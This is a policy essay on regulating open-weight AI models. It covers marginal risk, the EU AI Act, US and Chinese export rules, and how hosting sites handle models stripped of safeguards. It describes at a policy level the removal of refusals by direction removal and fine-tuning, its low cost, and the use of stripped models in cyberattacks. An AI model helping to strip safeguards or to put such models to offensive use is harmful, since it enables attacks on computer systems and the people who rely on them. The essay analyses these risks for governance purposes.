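Some companies already withhold only their strongest models. Cheung and Wang note that Alibaba published most of its Qwen family but kept Qwen 3 Max closed and sold access to it. Alibaba's reasons appear to have been commercial, but the same policy could improve safety. Chen Bing, a law scholar at Nankai University, has proposed three tiers for China: registration for basic models, a security assessment for frontier models, and in principle no open release for technology that is related to national security.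 Huang Li, another Chinese scholar, would bar the release of any model whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find vulnerabilities in computer systems.

Refusals are easy to remove, which supports this kind of policy, but the developer then has to measure which models are too capable once their refusals are gone. The line is also hard to draw. Programming and hacking skills overlap so much that a strict reading of Huang's criterion would cover most strong programming models. And withholding a model achieves little if a competitor publishes an equally capable one. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish what another considers too dangerous to release.

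The ease of removing safeguards most strongly supports worst-case testing before release, because an unmodified model's refusals are weak evidence of what an attacker could get from it. Özcan and colleagues would allow open release only with credible evidence that the developer can reduce the risks. This requirement would be hard on small developers, who may lack the staff and computing power for a serious test. It would also need criteria that outsiders could check, and OpenAI didn't provide such criteria for gpt-oss.

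Governments have mostly tested models too late to affect their release. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after its weights came out. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) wants the US Department of Commerce to publish a national security assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of release. That would warn defenders earlier, but the tests would be rushed, and people would already have the weights.

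### The argument over marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for judging open models by the risk they add. It defines marginal risk as the extra risk that an open model creates beyond closed models and existing tools such as search engines. To estimate it, an analyst identifies a specific threat, then assesses how serious it already is and how well existing defences work. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to earlier studies of misuse and found that most had skipped some of them and that the research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk.

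Under this approach, a model's alarming answers are weak evidence of risk if they repeat instructions that anyone can find in a library, because they may not help an attacker. The approach also weighs the benefits of release. Kapoor and colleagues argue that open models spread control over what AI may do, support research and competition, and reduce society's dependence on a few systems that could all fail in the same way. Research on refusal directions, for example, benefits from open models because it requires access to activations that developers of closed models seldom give to outsiders.

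Private hosting is especially valuable to users such as banks and ministries. Open models can also be much cheaper. AISI calculated that a run in its tests of simulated network attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model was less capable. Low prices also help attackers, but well-funded attackers could already afford the closed models, while small security teams often can't. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai defended the release of GLM-5.3 by saying that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too.

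There is little evidence about the total benefit of open models. Özcan and colleagues found few economic studies of advanced open models and inferred their value from older work on open-source software, including an estimate that such software contributes about 2.2% of GDP in the long run. This evidence only weakly supports releasing any particular model, because a small, harmless model might provide much of the same benefit.

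Critics of open release emphasise that it is permanent. AISI describes the publication of a highly cyber-capable model as a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Critics also think models are close to the point where this matters. In a report on Chinese open models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China cite an American developer's finding that GLM-5.3 could build complete software exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

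The same report describes breaches at several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October 2026. According to public accounts, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. This is evidence that criminals use open models, but it doesn't establish marginal risk, which would require showing that the attacker would have failed, or done less damage, with a closed model or ordinary hacking tools.

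A more basic objection concerns the baseline. Suppose a rule allows any release that adds no more than a fixed amount $m$ to what open models can already do. If existing models start at capability $c_0$, then after $n$ releases they can reach

$$c_n=c_0+nm,$$

even though every release passed. In the simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 averaged 17 of 32 steps, six more than GLM-5.2. A rule that allowed gains of six steps would have passed it, and three more such gains would be enough to complete the attack. OpenAI's own team raised this concern after its gpt-oss study. CNAS likewise argues for assessing what Chinese systems can do in absolute terms, as well as how far they trail American ones.

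Marginal risk still matters despite this objection. If an equally capable model stripped of its safeguards is already circulating, keeping a new one private prevents little harm. But the baseline has to stay fixed long enough for the comparison to show the total of small increases. For example, an assessment could compare each new model with what attackers could do two years earlier, as well as with last month's release.

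Both views can fit into one calculation about whether to wait. Let $q$ be the chance that another month of testing reveals a good reason not to publish, $H$ the harm that publication would then have added, and $b$ the benefit the public loses by waiting. A month's delay is worthwhile if

$$qH>b.$$

Supporters of open release tend to think $H$ is small, because attackers have other tools, and $b$ is large. Critics think $H$ could be enormous and is impossible to undo. If a dangerous model's safeguards are easy to remove, $H$ is larger, because refusal training will prevent little of the harm. This holds whether or not refusal directions transfer between models, since finding a new one takes so little effort.

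A senior engineer at Zhipu gave Cheung and Wang another reason to think that $H$ is small, saying that few people have the computing power to run the largest models at a dangerous scale. This was reasonable for private individuals, but people can now rent access to modified models for a small fee, and a well-funded criminal group can rent the hardware.

### The EU: duties for developers, few for those who strip models

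The EU's AI Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, which includes offering it for download. Article 53 gives them four main duties:

- to keep technical documentation for regulators
- to give information to businesses that build on the model
- to have a policy for complying with copyright law
- to publish a summary of the training data

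Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two. To qualify, they must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets others use, modify and distribute the model. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission interpreted the licence requirement strictly, excluding licences that require certain commercial users to obtain separate permission. This could affect several recent releases. Cornelißen describes GLM-5.3's licence as close to the permissive MIT licence except for one clause that applies above $10 billion, which might be enough to disqualify the developer from the exemption.

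The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the danger that the most capable models pose on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can add others. Under Article 55, the developers of these models must test them, including by attacking them, and must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The last duty makes little sense once the weights are public, but the others still apply.

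A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how developers can comply. Developers who follow it need safeguards that are robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, given how they plan to release the model. Read strictly, this standard is very hard to meet with open weights, since even the best defences against direction removal fail after brief fine-tuning. A developer could more plausibly argue that its model lacks the dangerous ability, perhaps because the developer filtered the training data. Özcan and colleagues note that the Code takes into account how hard it is to monitor open models after release and concentrates on safeguards and documentation beforehand.

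The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can demand that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A recall would stop the developer from distributing the weights but wouldn't affect copies that people had already downloaded.

Those who modify a model have duties too, but only after a substantial change. Under the Commission's guidelines, they normally become providers of a new general-purpose model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Direction removal comes nowhere near this. Fasano and colleagues used about 2,200 processor-hours to remove GLM-5.3's refusals. Even if every processor had performed $10^{15}$ operations per second throughout, the total would be

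$$2{,}200\times3{,}600\times10^{15}\approx 8\times10^{21}.$$

For a model at the systemic-risk threshold, a third of the original training is about $3.3\times10^{24}$ operations, or some 400 times more. A person who removes the safeguards from such a model and publishes the result would therefore usually take on none of the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Computing power is a sensible measure of how much someone has added to a model's abilities, but it measures the loss of safety very poorly. Other laws may still apply to what the person does with the model, but the AI Act leaves it almost entirely to the original developer to anticipate safeguard removal.

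### The US: voluntary tests and a warning about China

商傳媒 reports that the US government's voluntary testing framework, under which major developers submit new models for safety checks before release, doesn't cover open-source models. It also reports that no federal policy requires developers to build particular safeguards into their models. The Information (2026), in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, reported in November that the government was withholding the framework's details.

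US export controls don't restrict the release of open weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights. The Trump administration rescinded the rule two days before it was due to take effect, and Cheung and Wang wrote in August 2026 that nothing had replaced it. Chinese legal scholars have noted that uploading weights to a site such as Hugging Face counts as publication under US law, so the models can spread abroad without a licence.

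This also leaves American companies free to sell models stripped of their safeguards. When a start-up launched its modified GLM-5.3, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that US firms were selling dangerous capabilities without any oversight, 商傳媒 reported.

The most prominent proposals in Congress concern where models come from. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of the House committees on homeland security and on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, use Chinese open models. They found that such models were already common across the American economy because they were cheap, adaptable and good.

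The chairs compare this with the spread of Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace. They think models will be harder to trace, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing its origin. They also say people can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's latest model for a few thousand dollars, which is consistent with what Fasano and colleagues spent.

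*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several of the report's 12 recommendations, including a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, systematic evaluation of those models, and an "AI bill of materials" that would record which models a product contains. Many of the recommendations would take effect only if Congress made them law.

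These measures would do more to reduce dependence on China than to prevent safeguard removal. A ban on federal contractors using GLM-5.3 wouldn't stop a criminal from downloading it. The chairs also want the US to build competitive open models, but people could remove the safeguards from those just as easily. Evaluation would help more with misuse, provided that the evaluators removed the models' refusals first and tested American open models the same way.

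### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control list, 23 of them in AI. The proposal would ban exports of 14 and require a licence to export the other 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

A large model's core technology would need a licence if it met any one of three conditions, as 荣 (2026) explains in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in a Chinese magazine:

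- training took at least $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters
- its capabilities rank among the top ten in the world

The last condition would shift as the field advances, so an unchanged model could drop off the list. The draft would also ban exporting models trained on the most sensitive national data, whatever their size.

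Open releases face much looser rules. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, quotes the commerce ministry as saying that technology already public through open-source release or academic papers would be exempt. New open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences, which the ministry says would be approved almost immediately. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and would exceed the size limit, but 荣 expects the published version to face no real restriction. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also exceeds the limit and wouldn't be exempt, because Baidu hasn't published the weights.

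The controls would be stricter for a closed model that a company deploys on servers abroad than for an open one that anyone abroad can download and change. A rule based on the danger of stripped models would do nearly the opposite. The ministry does give the risk of misuse as a reason for the list, which includes AI methods for generating malicious code and finding vulnerabilities. It is unclear whether a general model that is good at these tasks, such as GLM-5.3, would count as such a technology. If it did, the automatic licence for open-source releases might still allow its release, unless the final rules put the ability on the prohibited list.

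Part of the system is already in force. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register before exporting any listed technology, according to a ministry spokesperson in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and received clearance for open release and overseas licensing. The ministries accepted comments on the draft until 15 November, with a final version to follow, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026).

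China has strategic reasons to keep allowing open-weight releases. Cheung and Wang argue that open models help its companies compensate for a shortage of computing power, give domestic chipmakers models to optimise for, and win users in developing countries. Officials have nevertheless talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limits on the most advanced models. With registration, the government would at least know which models were about to leave the country, and it could later add a safety test to the process.

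### What a hosting site can do

Hugging Face decides for itself which modified models to host. Stokel-Walker reports that its content policy forbids models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. The policy doesn't clearly forbid a model just because someone has removed its refusals. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* notes that the site also reserves the right to act case by case on content outside its listed categories, under a clause that sets no criteria or procedure.

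In October 2026 Hugging Face removed a modified GLM-5.3 that its maker had explicitly advertised for offensive hacking. In November the same maker still had several other modified models on the site, including another GLM-5.3 without refusals, which users could download after accepting some conditions. Some models that other people promoted for offensive hacking also remained. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed that model and left the others.

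A rule about what a model is designed for is hard to apply to stripped models. It could ban one copy and allow another with identical weights because the first has a more aggressive description, and an uploader could comply by changing the description. The site could instead ban every model without refusals, but that would also remove copies used by researchers to study safeguards and by security professionals for authorised testing. Andrew Arditi, whose work established the refusal direction, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about whether the site should host such models.

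As a middle course, a hosting site could test the most capable modified models for dangerous abilities and give only verified users access to those that have them. It would have few models to test, because only a small share of the thousands of modified models derive from the strongest originals. The site would have to check who its users were, since asking them to click a button to accept conditions will stop almost nobody.

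Hugging Face also seems to rely partly on reports from outsiders. When Transformer asked about deepfake tools for *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, the company said its team was always working to identify prohibited content and asked people to report any they found. It didn't answer a further question about whether it proactively searched for such tools.

Removing a model from one site often moves it to another. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced that it would ban models depicting real people, after pressure from payment processors. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how Civitai users organised to re-upload more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Advance notice made this easier, and such image models are usually small files. A language model stripped of its safeguards that takes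 up hundreds of gigabytes is harder to store and share, so takedowns might work better against the largest models.

Even then, a determined attacker can replace a deleted copy by making a new one from the original weights, which costs little even for GLM-5.3. Takedowns could have a larger effect on everyone else. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that there was a difference between criminals being able to remove safeguards themselves and a major site distributing the results to anyone who wants them. Many people who would download a model without safeguards in a few clicks wouldn't learn to make one or search for it on an obscure site.

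Cloud providers are another point of control for the largest models, because few people own enough hardware to run them. CNAS has proposed that the US Department of Commerce set security testing practices for cloud providers that deploy and monitor models from untrusted developers. These practices could also cover copies whose safeguards have been removed, although a provider may be unable to tell what a customer is running without inspecting the customer's private data.
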